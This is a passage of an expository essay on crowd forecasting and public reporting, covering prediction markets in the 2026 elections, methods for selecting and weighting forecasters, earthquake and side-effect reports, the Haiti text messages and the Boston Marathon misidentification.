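Even a market that beats every specialist may need specialists. Traders can read opinion polls, epidemiologists' models and the judgements of regional experts before they bet, and some traders are experts themselves. If a market takes an expert's forecast of 60 per cent and improves it to 65 per cent because of one extra piece of news, it will be more accurate than the expert. But without the expert's forecast, it might have started at 40 per cent. Beating specialists while using their work is a much easier task than replacing them. (Which of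 the traders supply a market's accuracy is a separate question.)

### The elections of 2026

Prediction markets and specialists both forecast the same races in the American midterm elections of November 2026. The specialists used statistical models built from polls and other data. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* analysis, which found that the markets performed no better than these models for most of the campaign. The markets did better close to election day, when the polls and forecasts were going out of date.

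Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, reports a clearer win for the markets, which largely beat late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. But polls measure how people say they will vote, and forecasters need a model to turn that into a probability of winning. Raw polls are easier to beat than a good model, and a few prominent races are a small sample. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, says his own model was better calibrated than both Kalshi and Polymarket. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though he says the *Times* reached it too. Overall, the midterms look like a draw, with the markets ahead at the end because they could react to news faster.

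In October, prediction markets performed poorly in two elections. The day before the second round of Brazil's presidential election, bettors gave Flávio Bolsonaro an 83 per cent chance of winning, while a Datafolha poll showed a tie (The Rio Times, *Brazil Bettors Back Flávio Bolsonaro at 83%*, 2026). Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won. In Israel, Gadi Eisenkot led on Polymarket before and throughout election day, but partial results then favoured Benjamin Netanyahu (Padova, *פעמיים בשלושה ימים*, 2026). Three days after the vote, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket still disagreed about who would be the next prime minister.

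The Irish Times' *Lula's shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) is right, because bettors gave Lula a 17 per cent chance, and an event with that chance should happen about one time in six. The result is still some evidence against the bettors. If the poll was right and each candidate had a 50 per cent chance, Lula's victory was about three times as likely as the bettors' odds implied. Someone who had thought the two views equally plausible before the election should now be about 75 per cent confident in the poll's. But few people should have thought them equally plausible, since the markets have a long record on other events and this was only one election.

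Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes *The Wall Street Journal* on upsets in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, where markets had given the favourites chances as high as 90 per cent. We can't judge the markets from these three upsets without knowing how many such favourites there were. If there were 20, each with an 85 per cent chance, we would expect three to lose, and a newspaper has little reason to report on the 17 that won.

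## Does the accuracy come from the whole crowd or from a skilled few?

A prediction market's price can be accurate even if most of its traders know very little, though people often cite these markets as proof that large crowds forecast well. A 2026 working paper, *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, argues that this is true of Polymarket. Roberto Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung studied the platform's complete trading history from 2023 to 2025, which covered 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trades. They conclude that its accuracy reflects "the wisdom of an informed minority, not the wisdom of crowds" (quoted in Wilkins, *If You Bet on Polymarket*).

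Profit alone doesn't show that a trader is informed, because many people who bet at random come out ahead. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes how the researchers separated skill from luck. They kept the event, size, price and timing of each account's trades but randomly reassigned whether the account had bought or sold, flipping all its trades on the same event together. They repeated this 10,000 times per account and classed an account as skilled if its real profit was higher than in at least 95 per cent of the random versions. By this test, 54,477 accounts, or 3.14 per cent, were skilled. Another 29 per cent made money but didn't pass, and about 67 per cent lost money.

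Of the accounts that passed the test on one set of events, 44 per cent passed again on a different set. This is better evidence of skill than the 3.14 per cent, since up to 5 per cent of people who guess at random would pass a test like this. If lucky accounts pass a second time 5 per cent of the time and skilled ones always do, about 41 per cent of the accounts that passed the first time must be skilled. If skilled accounts sometimes fail, the share must be higher. For comparison, only about 10 per cent of mutual-fund managers classified as skilled keep that classification in published studies.

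The skilled accounts' trades also predicted later prices and final outcomes. The majority generated most of the trading but did not make prices more accurate, according to Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*

It is less clear what the skilled accounts are good at. A paper summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* found that no type of trader picked the right side more often than prices implied, and that whether traders made money depended on getting a good price. The random-direction test could count getting a good price as skill, because reversing a purchase at a good price turns it into a sale at a bad one. Nechepurenko adds that the test groups together very different abilities, such as reading injury news faster than other sports bettors.

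Some informed traders may have inside information. The test can't identify people who trade on it only once, so the researchers separately flagged 1,950 accounts that opened within a week before an event, made at least $1,000 on it and then stopped trading. Some of these probably belong to lucky newcomers. But in April 2026, US prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information to make about $410,000 on Polymarket from the operation that captured Venezuela's president. If trades like these make a price accurate, its accuracy isn't evidence of how well people judge public information.

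Evidence from another platform also suggests that a minority of traders sets prices. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) used data that Kalshi supplied on its 2024 election markets. People who traded only once put 73 per cent of their money on Kamala Harris. Those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 per cent of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their neighbourhoods had voted, though neighbourhood is a crude measure of someone's politics. Kalshi's prices were more accurate than the polling models in the presidential race, but largely because they gave Donald Trump a higher chance. That is close to a single correct prediction, even if each state is counted separately.

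### Do the other 97 per cent matter?

One reply is that 3 per cent of a very large crowd is still a large crowd. Wilkins estimates that there were about 21,000 winners by applying the percentage to Polymarket's monthly users, but the study counted more than twice as many. However, the study counted accounts rather than people, and those accounts were spread over 98,906 events, so a typical market may have had only a few skilled traders. Even so, nobody knew in advance who the skilled traders would be, and an open market let all of them try.

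The other traders also provide the money that makes research worthwhile. *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* (2024) argues that well-informed traders come to a market to profit from people who bet for fun. Suppose careful research shows that an event has a 60 per cent chance. If casual bettors keep the price at 50 cents, the researcher can expect to make 10 cents on each contract. If everyone else has done the same research, the price is already 60 cents and the researcher can expect to make nothing. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* says that uninformed traders push prices away from the truth, but that without them information may never reach the market.

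The bettors' losses that fund informed traders' profits can be quite predictable. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". This gives market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, enough profit to cover their losses to informed traders.

Markets also seem to do worse when informed traders have little to gain. Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi's contracts on 24 congressional districts, which drew less than $250,000 in total, were less accurate than a polling model (a Brier score of 0.241 against 0.192, where lower is better). On PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract in 2016, people's bets followed their party more closely.

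This is a good argument for open markets, but it doesn't show that the majority's opinions make the price accurate. A price is roughly an average of opinions weighted by money. If 97 people with $10 each think an event has a 50 per cent chance, and three people with $1,000 each think it has a 70 per cent chance, the simple average is 50.6 per cent, but the weighted average is about 65 per cent. A sponsor who could identify the three might do better to pay them directly.

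### Averaging the best few

Following the person with the best past record, the obvious way to use a skilled minority, often fails because that record is partly luck. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. In the next six months, he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

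They recommend averaging the estimates of the top three to six people instead, a method now known as a select crowd. They tested it on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The small groups consistently beat the person with the best record and did at least as well as the whole crowd. In Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll describes averaging the forecasts of the ten economists who had been most accurate over the previous five quarters. Their average beat the full panel's, and adding more economists made it less accurate.

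Correlated error explains why a few skilled forecasters can be enough. Suppose 50 forecasters have random errors of typical size 20 that correlate at 0.5. Their average misses by about 14.3. If the best five have errors of typical size 16, with the same correlation, their average misses by about 12.4. But if the errors were independent, the average of all 50 would miss by only 2.8 and that of the best five by 7.2, so discarding anyone would be a mistake.

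Selection worked less well on Metaculus. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, used 1,033 questions to compare the median forecast of everyone with that of the 5 to 30 people with the highest reputation scores. The select groups never clearly beat the full crowd. Removing even the forecasters with the lowest scores made the crowd slightly less accurate.

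This conflicts with the results for economists, but the comparison put small groups at a disadvantage. The questions stayed open for a long time. A large crowd always includes someone who has just read the news, while five good forecasters may have left old forecasts in place. The reputation score also partly measured participation. The analysis is better evidence about running a forecasting website than about whether five people who update on the same day can beat a crowd of 200.

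### Giving more weight to people who add something

A person with an excellent record can add nothing to a crowd if everyone else would have given the same answers. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) therefore measure each person's contribution by how much worse the crowd would have done without them. They average this over past questions, drop everyone whose average is negative, and weight the others in proportion to their averages.

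Suppose three people give an event chances of 40, 50 and 90 per cent, and it happens. Their mean is 60 per cent, with a squared error of 0.16. Without the third person, the mean would have been 45 per cent and the squared error about 0.30, so that person's contribution is 0.14. Without the first, the mean would have been 70 per cent and the squared error 0.09, so the first person's contribution is −0.07. If all three had said 90 per cent, they would have had good scores but contributions of zero, because removing any one of them would not have changed the mean.

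Budescu and Chen tested this on 104 events, with 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten of them. Weighting volunteers by their contribution to the crowd's accuracy reduced the Brier score from about 0.163 for a simple average to 0.117, a 28 per cent improvement. An equally weighted average of only the 220 positive contributors gave a 17 per cent improvement, so most of the gain came from choosing whom to include. Weighting people by their own past scores did worse than the simple average, possibly in part because volunteers chose their questions and somebody who picked easy ones would have looked skilled.

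A harder test used 90 new events, with weights based only on events that had already ended. Weighting improved the forecast on 71 of the 90. The paper reports an overall improvement of 39 per cent, but its average scores imply about 26 per cent by the measure used in the first test. The weighted forecasts were worse than the simple average on the economic questions.

The method also depends on people in the crowd knowing something about the subject. For professional forecasts of European inflation, weighting improved the score by about 7 per cent. For economic growth, the improvement was only about 2 per cent and not statistically significant, and the weighted forecast was still less accurate than giving every range of outcomes the same probability.

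### Superforecasters and extreme probabilities

Selecting superforecasters, as the Good Judgment Project did, requires a large pool of volunteers and many questions with known answers. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho found in *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (2023) that past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy, which supports selecting this way. But the selected forecasters will lose some of their lead. If half the variation in yearly scores is luck, and scores follow a bell curve, the top 2 per cent will average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the first year but only 1.2 in the second.

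*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that asking people for probabilities and running a market were equally good ways to identify elite forecasters, and that the advantage of using such forecasters held with both methods. It recommends small, select crowds. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from selection alone, because being chosen, paid or called a superforecaster may also make people try harder.

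Extremising an average forecast, as the winning formula in the IARPA tournament did, requires no ranking of individuals. A common formula replaces the average $p$ with

$$p^* = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a},$$

where $a$ is greater than 1. Suppose three people start from even odds and each finds a different, independent clue that justifies a forecast of 70 per cent. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so somebody with all three would have odds of $(7/3)^3$, about 12.7 to 1, or a probability of about 93 per cent. The formula gives the same answer with $a = 3$.

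If the three people had all found the same clue, the right forecast would be 70 per cent, and moving it to 93 per cent would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.26. An organiser therefore needs past questions to estimate how far to push forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent. Metaculus's formula, which extremises and gives better forecasters more weight, beat the website's ordinary median in most comparisons, but we can't tell from that result how much each adjustment contributed. Extremising should do little for a market whose prices are already well calibrated.

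### The surprisingly popular answer

All of these methods rely on past answers, so they don't help when a new group answers a single question. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) instead ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in the state. Giving more weight to confident people doesn't help, because those who said yes and those who said no were about equally confident. But people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while people who knew about Harrisburg expected to be in the minority.

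Prelec and colleagues explain the method by imagining two possible worlds. If Philadelphia is the capital, 90 per cent of people will say yes. If it isn't, 60 per cent will. People know these percentages but not which world they live in. Suppose they also start out thinking the two worlds equally likely, and treat their own hunch as evidence. Someone who leans towards yes then gives a 60 per cent chance to the world where Philadelphia is the capital, and predicts that 78 per cent will say yes. Someone who leans towards no gives it a 20 per cent chance and predicts 66 per cent. In the real world, 60 per cent say yes, so the average prediction is

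$$0.6 \times 78 + 0.4 \times 66 = 73.2 \text{ per cent}.$$

"Yes" gets 60 per cent of the vote, which is less than people predicted. "No" is therefore the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

Over 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 per cent on state capitals but only 14 per cent on general knowledge. The rule also helped with the prices of artworks. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so most of them guess low. When a work was worth $100,000, a majority of the panel recognised that it was worth more than $30,000 only 10 per cent of the time. The rule in effect chose a high price if about 25 per cent of the panel voted for it.

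The method can also overturn a correct majority. Suppose 10 per cent of people believe a false rumour. The other 90 per cent think that only 5 per cent believe it, and the believers think 20 per cent do. The average prediction is 6.5 per cent, which is below the actual 10 per cent, so the rumour is surprisingly popular and the method picks it. Prelec and colleagues prove that their rule finds the best answer given the available evidence, but only for people who reason correctly about how others would vote.

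More complicated questions also require much more from each person. Five options can be ranked in 120 ways, and with a direct extension of the method, everyone would have to predict how many people will choose each ranking. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) examines ways to avoid needing so many predictions.

### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a well-known proof that a random group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best ones, which seems to be a reason not to select the best people at all. The proof is separate from Page's diversity prediction theorem because it models a search for a good solution, not the averaging of estimates. Members take turns improving a solution, each working until they get stuck, and the group stops when nobody can improve it further.

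Suppose a problem has four possible solutions, worth 10, 20, 30 and 40. Ann can get from 10 or 20 to 30, but no further. Bob can get from 10 to 20 and from 30 to 40, but gets stuck at 20. Averaged over the four starting points, Ann reaches 32.5 and Bob 30. Adding a second person who thinks exactly like Ann doesn't improve her result, but adding Bob does, because together they always reach 40.

The theorem works in much the same way. It assumes that even the best individual sometimes gets stuck, and that for every imperfect solution, somebody in the population can improve it. If the random group is large enough, it will almost certainly include everyone needed to reach the best solution. If the pool of candidates is also large enough, the group of top performers consists entirely of copies of the single best person.

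The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem as published needed an extra assumption and that the corrected version was nearly trivial. She also argued that randomness, not diversity, explained the random groups' success in Hong and Page's simulations. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* adds that the theorem compares a diverse group with one imperfect individual, and that in a fairer comparison the able group can win, even if its members are fairly alike. The result, which Page has called "a mathematical truth", holds only for groups that meet its assumptions.

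Daniel Singer replied to Thompson in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that diversity explains the simulation results. The simulations are also a better argument than the theorem, because the members of their able groups are not exact copies of one another. But Patrick Grim and colleagues found in 2019 that the result depends on the problem. When good solutions lie close to other good solutions, groups of the best performers can do better.

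The critics seem right that the theorem can't justify replacing experts with randomly chosen members of the public. Laypeople may all lack the idea needed to improve a solution, in which case adding more of them won't help. But the theorem does illustrate why someone hiring a second expert should consider whether that person thinks differently from the first.

### When is selection worth its cost?

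The answer depends largely on whether past accuracy reflects skill. In the example with 50 forecasters, choosing five for their better records reduced the expected squared error from 204 to about 154 if those records reflected skill, but raised it to 240 if they were pure luck. An organiser should therefore select forecasters this way only if the chance that the records reflect skill is above about 42 per cent, before counting the cost of collecting them.

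That effort is easiest to justify when the same people will answer many similar questions and the answers become known quickly, as with quarterly inflation forecasts. Budescu and Chen required at least ten past events from each person, and a presentation by the Good Judgment Project describes a 46 per cent saving with 15 contributors and 40 practice questions. For stock picking, where luck plays a large part, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri note in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* that following the whole crowd is hard to beat. Someone with a single question and no track records should probably take a simple average or majority vote, and ask people to predict others' answers if there is reason to think the majority shares a misconception.

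## How reliable are reports that the public sends in?

Most of the crowds described so far answered a question they were asked. Public reports are observations that people choose to send in, such as a text message about a collapsed building or a form about a drug's side effects. A single report can be accurate and very useful, but it is risky to treat many reports as a crowd's answer, because nobody knows what the people who didn't send one would have said.

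A poll counts the answers of people who noticed nothing, but those people usually don't send in public reports. Neither do people whose phones are dead or who have never heard of the reporting system. Errors in public reports also may not cancel out. Some visitors to the Plymouth fair guessed too high and others too low, but hardly anyone reports not hearing a gunshot, so little offsets a false report of one. A hundred reports may also come from one witness and 99 people who read that witness's post, rather than from a hundred witnesses.

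The number of reports from a place is

$$N \times a \times r,$$

where $N$ is the population, $a$ is the share of people affected and $r$ is the share of those affected who send a report. Suppose an earthquake damages the homes of 2 per cent of people in a city of 100,000, and 5 per cent of them report it. That makes 100 reports. In a village of 2,000, half the people have damaged homes, but the phone mast is down and only 1 per cent of them report it, which makes 10. The city sends ten times as many reports, although damage is 25 times as common in the village.

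Dividing by population corrects only part of the error. The city then has one report per thousand people and the village has five, so the village correctly ranks first, but damage there looks only five times as common as in the city. The reporting rate $r$ can also change. If a television programme mentions the number for reporting damage and $r$ doubles in the city, the city's reports will double without any new damage.

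### Did You Feel It?

The US Geological Survey (USGS) has collected public reports of earthquakes since 1999 through a website called "Did You Feel It?". People answer questions such as whether it was difficult to stand or objects fell off shelves. Software converts their answers into an intensity, a measure of how strongly the ground shook where they were, from 1 (not felt) to just over 9 (violent).

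Seismologists can check these intensities against measured ground motion. Atkinson and Wald (2007), in *"Did you feel it?" Intensity data*, found them "surprisingly good", and good enough to reveal that earthquakes of the same magnitude shake a wider area in the central and eastern United States than in California. Knodel, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *The Intensity Gap*, add that the reports are accurate when many people respond, and the USGS now uses them in its official maps of shaking.

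This works largely because the intensity depends on what people report, not on how many people report it. If five people in one town and 500 in another all describe moderate shaking, both towns get a moderate intensity. People can also overestimate or underestimate the shaking, so averaging removes some of the error, as it does in a polled crowd.

However, the people who respond are a tiny and unusual minority. Knodel and colleagues studied 1,758 earthquakes in 151 countries between 2009 and 2020. On average, about 20 people responded per million exposed to shaking, and the highest rate for any country in any year was about one in 200. Countries where many people spoke English or Spanish, the only languages the form supported, sent about 17 more responses per million than other countries. People also sent more responses where internet access was better.

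Public attention can matter more than any of these factors. After a 2021 earthquake near Chiba, Japan, a resident's tweet urged others to fill in the American form, and some used translation software to do so. More than 17,000 people in the affected area visited the form. Knodel and colleagues examined web traffic for 40 earthquakes outside the United States, and this one accounted for 63 per cent of all visitors from the affected areas.

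Self-selection could also distort the intensities themselves. Each extra step on the intensity scale was associated with about nine more responses per million people, so people who feel strong shaking are probably more likely to respond. Suppose 900 people in a town feel shaking of intensity 3, and another 100, on upper floors, feel intensity 5. The true average is 3.2. If 1 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second respond, the average reported intensity is about 4.1.

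Yet intensities based on public reports can be lower than those that experts assign. *Algorithmically determined versus traditional macroseismic intensity assignments* attributes this partly to the software, which ignores reports of noise and can't assign an intensity above 9.05. Experts also consider what percentage of people felt the earthquake, which is often impossible to tell from volunteers' reports. Experts' intensities can be inaccurate too, especially for old earthquakes. Hough (2013), in *Spatial variability of "Did You Feel It?" intensity data*, found that maps based on historical accounts tend to imply more widespread damage than modern earthquakes of similar size cause. This is probably another effect of self-selection, because people wrote down the most dramatic effects.

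A lack of reports can sometimes be informative too. Earlier intensity maps ignored postal districts with no reports, but John Boatwright and Eleyne Phillips of the USGS found that including these districts can improve the maps, according to PreventionWeb's *Non-reporting "Did You Feel It" areas can improve intensity maps*. How informative a lack of reports is depends on how many would be expected. At 20 reports per million people, about 20 should come from a city of a million after a typical earthquake, so if none do, the shaking was probably weak. A town of 50,000 should produce one on average, and even if people decide independently whether to respond, there will be none about 37 per cent of the time.

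### Text messages from Haiti

When an earthquake devastated Haiti on 12 January 2010, the country had no seismic stations. Knodel and colleagues point out that reports to "Did You Feel It?" were the only measurements of the shaking taken on the ground. Haitians sent far more information by text message. Within four days, they could text their location and needs to a free number. Volunteers translated the messages and put them on an online map run by Ushahidi, an organisation that builds software for this purpose.

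Corbane, Lemoine and Kauffmann (2012), in *Relationship between the spatial distribution of SMS messages reporting needs*, tested whether these messages could have revealed where buildings had collapsed. They compared 1,645 mapped reports from a part of Port-au-Prince about nine kilometres square with a survey in which volunteers had graded the damage to 161,281 buildings from aerial photographs. The volunteers classed 33,796 buildings, or 21 per cent, as very heavily damaged or destroyed. The survey took two months, whereas most of the reports arrived within two weeks. The survey was also an imperfect standard for comparison, because when surveyors checked 6,492 of the buildings from the ground, only 61 per cent of the grades from the photographs were right.

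Corbane and colleagues counted the reports within various distances of heavily damaged buildings. For distances between 1 and 3.5 km, they found more reports than they would have expected if reports and damage were unrelated. For distances under a kilometre, they found no statistically significant link, so rescuers could not have used the pattern to find the right street. Many messages gave only vague addresses, and 17 of them ended up at a single point on the map.

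The dispute began before this paper came out. In iRevolution's *How Crowdsourced Data Can Predict Crisis Impact* (2010), Patrick Meier of Ushahidi called the early results "rather stunning" and wrote that the messages could predict damage "with surprisingly high accuracy". Ball, Klingner and Lum replied in *Crowdsourced data is not a substitute for real statistics* (2011), on the blog of Benetech, a technology non-profit, that the messages merely reflected where the buildings were. A district with more buildings has more people to send messages and more buildings that can collapse, so messages and damage will be correlated even if people's decisions to text have nothing to do with damage.

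When Lum reanalysed the data and accounted for the number of buildings in each area, the messages added almost nothing to a prediction of the damage. If anything, areas with more messages had slightly fewer damaged buildings than expected. Most of the messages asked for food, water or medical help, and people may have left the worst areas before sending them. Ball and colleagues concluded that a pre-earthquake map of the city would have been a better guide than the messages. In a follow-up, *Issues with Crowdsourced Data Part 2* (2011), they compare the original finding to the correlation between children's reading skill and shoe size, which exists because both increase with age.

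Meier objected in iRevolution's *An Open Letter to the Good People at Benetech* (2011) that Benetech's expertise was in human rights, not disaster response, but this doesn't affect the statistics. A better objection is that Lum had to reconstruct the dataset because the original study did not give its exact boundaries, but her version was very similar, with 1,651 messages instead of 1,645.

Some of the evidence from Corbane and colleagues also supports the critics. Reports clustered around undamaged buildings as well, though less strongly than around heavily damaged ones, and the paper lists building density as something still to investigate. Its map of predicted damage looks much like the map of actual damage, but the model behind it used the locations of 1,000 damaged buildings as well as the messages, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the messages alone could have predicted the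 damage. The critics seem right about Port-au-Prince, although this was one earthquake in one city.

Ball and colleagues called the system extremely effective at communicating specific needs, and a text saying that a relative is trapped is useful whether or not the sender is representative of anyone else. They objected to inferring the overall pattern from the number of messages. They expected this to be even less reliable for violence than for earthquakes, because the perpetrators may stop people from reporting. For example, a massacre in a village that soldiers have sealed off might produce no messages, while a scuffle in a busy square might produce hundreds.

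### Drug side effects

Medicine regulators also depend on voluntary reports. These traditionally came from doctors and other health professionals, but many countries now accept them from patients too. It is hard to measure how accurate the reports are because each one records only a suspicion that a drug caused a problem. Most studies therefore compare patients' reports with professionals' reports, which are also self-selected and can't serve as ground truth.

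One such comparison used 5,180 reports from patients and 20,949 from professionals, all sent to Britain's Yellow Card Scheme between October 2005 and September 2007. According to *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance*, about the same proportion of each group's reports described serious reactions. Patients typically listed more suspected reactions per report and described them in more detail. The two groups also differed in which drugs and reactions they reported. A literature review cited in *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* found that between 11 and 35 per cent of the reactions patients reported were missing from professionals' reports. The drugs may not have caused some of those reactions, so the figure doesn't measure how many real side effects the professionals missed.

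The groups probably differ because they notice different things. *Indirect and Direct 65+ Patient Reporting* examined reports about anti-inflammatory painkillers in older people. Professionals reported kidney failure and bleeding much more often, while patients and other non-professionals more often reported pain, headaches and fatigue. Doctors may not think tiredness is worth reporting. Patients may not know that their kidneys are failing until a doctor orders a blood test, so adding more patients would not do much to fill the gap in reports of kidney failure.

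Both groups leave most side effects unreported. *Severity and Management of Adverse Drug Reactions Reported by Patients* cites a systematic review that put the share reported at 6 per cent, and other estimates of between 9 and 15 per cent. Multiplying the number of reports by about 17 would not reliably correct for this, because the reporting rate differs between drugs and over time. Suppose two drugs have the same number of users and 60 reports each. If people report 6 per cent of the first drug's side effects, but news coverage has raised the rate to 20 per cent for the second, then the first drug had 1,000 side effects and the second had 300.

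Some reports will also concern illnesses that the drug didn't cause. If a million people take a harmless drug for a month, and one person in 10,000 would have had a stroke that month anyway, 100 of them will have strokes. If 6 per cent of those strokes are reported, the regulator gets six reports about a harmless drug. Such reports can be a good reason to investigate, but they can't establish how common a side effect is or whether the drug causes it.

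### The wrong man in Boston

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Users of the discussion website Reddit started a forum to find the bombers by searching photographs of the scene. On the afternoon of 18 April, the FBI released grainy pictures of two suspects and asked the public for help. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit said that one of the suspects looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University who had been missing for a month.

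A resemblance like this is very weak evidence because of the base rate. If one young man in 10,000 looks like the person in a blurry picture, and the picture could show any of a million young men, about 100 will look right and at least 99 of those will be innocent. Searching more photographs will turn up more innocent matches. The forum also had no good way to count the evidence against a match, because people who recognised nobody in the pictures had little reason to post.

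The rumour stayed small for several hours. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) found that people sent between one and three tweets a minute linking Tripathi to the bombing, most of them speculative. Many of the tweets linked to the same Reddit thread, according to *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* (Maddock, Starbird and colleagues, 2015). Meanwhile, hateful messages had begun to appear on the Facebook page that Tripathi's family had set up to find him, and the family took the page down shortly after 10 p.m. (*Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings*, WGBH, 2013). At least one Twitter user thought the page's disappearance was "weird", so something the rumour had caused now looked like evidence for it.

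At 2:43 a.m., during a police chase in which one of the real Boston Marathon bombers died, someone tweeted that Boston police had identified the suspects as Mike Mulugeta and Sunil Tripathi. Seven minutes later, another tweet attributed the names to the police scanner, which lets anyone listen to officers' radio. The police had not mentioned Tripathi on the scanner. According to CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015), an officer had spelled out the surname Mulugeta as "M as in Mike" in an unrelated matter.

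People took the second tweet as independent confirmation of what Reddit users had been saying. The Dish's *Suspects Identified* (2013) quotes one journalist who wrote that night, "Wow Reddit was right about the missing Brown student per the scanner", and another who pointed out that scanner reports are always unconfirmed. Talking Points Memo's *Coda* says a theory that had seemed absurd suddenly looked proven. But Tripathi's name had already been circulating online for seven hours, and whoever added it to the tweet had most likely seen it there, in which case the tweet only repeated the rumour.

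The false claims then spread quickly. Starbird and colleagues counted 40 in one ten-minute period after 2:40 a.m. and 4,690 in a later one around 3 a.m. Over the whole episode, they found 22,819 tweets that spread the rumour and 4,485 that corrected it. About 80 per cent of the tweets that presented the rumour as fact were retweets, which forward someone else's message. In the terms used earlier for correlated errors, copies of one claim have a correlation of 1, so those thousands of tweets had an effective crowd size close to one.

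Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a man is guilty, and a reliable source is ten times as likely to name him if he is guilty as if he is innocent. If one such source names him, the probability of guilt rises to about 9 per cent. If a second and a third name him independently, it rises to about 50 and then 91 per cent. But if everyone after the first source is only repeating it, the probability stays at about 9 per cent.

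Professional journalists repeated the rumour too. Reporters from major news organisations phoned the family through the night, and Tripathi's sister missed 58 calls between 3 and 4 a.m. One reporter stated as fact in a voicemail that the police scanner had identified her brother. On Twitter, there were nearly as many corrections as false claims at 5:21 a.m., as people quoted an NBC statement that Tripathi was not a suspect. Corrections outnumbered false claims at 6:48 a.m., as news spread that the Associated Press had named one of the real suspects. The crowd eventually corrected itself, largely by passing on professional reporting. It did much worse with a false story about a girl killed while running the marathon, which had 44 false tweets for every correction.

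Tripathi's body was found in a Rhode Island river on 23 April. He had killed himself on the day he went missing, a month before the bombing. Hern (2013) reports in *Reddit matures, and apologises* that Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, apologised for "online witch hunts and dangerous speculation". Reddit closed the forum, and the forum's creator called it a mistake.

The same users were more helpful when they only transcribed what they heard on the scanner. A freelance photojournalist told CJR that their transcripts led him to an FBI search and to the place where soldiers were gathering. He could check those reports by going there, but people reading the tweets about Tripathi couldn't check them that way.

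### False reports on purpose

Open reporting also makes it easy to lie, although nobody needed to lie for the Boston rumour to spread. iRevolution's *Wag the Dog, or How Falsifying Crowdsourced Data Can Be a Pain* suggests that a repressive government could send false reports to a crisis map. Allen and colleagues, who had laypeople rate news articles, warn that systems in which users flag false stories have the same weakness. A political group, perhaps using automated accounts, can flag accurate stories it dislikes. They argue that a platform can largely avoid this by inviting randomly chosen users to judge a story, or by hiring people to do it.

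Suppose a platform has a million users, and 500 of them are working together. An accurate story might get 20 flags from ordinary readers who misjudge it. If anyone can flag the story, the group can raise the count to 520. If the platform instead asks 50 randomly chosen users, the chance of picking any member of the group is about 2.5 per cent, and one vote in 50 would rarely change the result. The group would need to control about half of all accounts to have an even chance of winning the vote.

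This protection is weaker if most people ignore the invitation. If every attacker accepts but only 2 per cent of other users do, the attackers make up about 2.4 per cent of respondents, nearly 50 times their share of all users. They would then need only about 20,000 accounts to make up half of the respondents, and fake accounts may be cheap. A platform that relies on random invitations therefore has to get a decent response rate and screen out suspicious accounts, as Allen and colleagues suggest.

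Inviting people at random also works only for questions they can answer. Almost anyone can read an article and judge it, but a randomly chosen person is unlikely to have seen a particular building collapse. An organiser could contact random people in the affected area and ask what they saw, which would also show how many saw nothing. But this is slow and difficult just after a disaster, when the first news of a trapped family will probably come from someone the organiser hasn't contacted.

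## How should public reports be combined with expert checks?

The number of public reports is a poor measure of how common something is, but members of the public notice things where no expert is watching, and often notice them first. An organiser has to rely on whoever happens to witness a collapsed building, but can choose who judges their reports.

This suggests a division of labour. The public reports quickly and covers a lot of ground. Several reviewers, who may be laypeople or practised amateurs, independently sort the reports. Experts settle the disputed, rare or high-stakes cases and check a random sample of the rest. The evidence for each part is better than the evidence for the whole arrangement, which researchers seem not to have tested.

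### Sorting 10,000 reports

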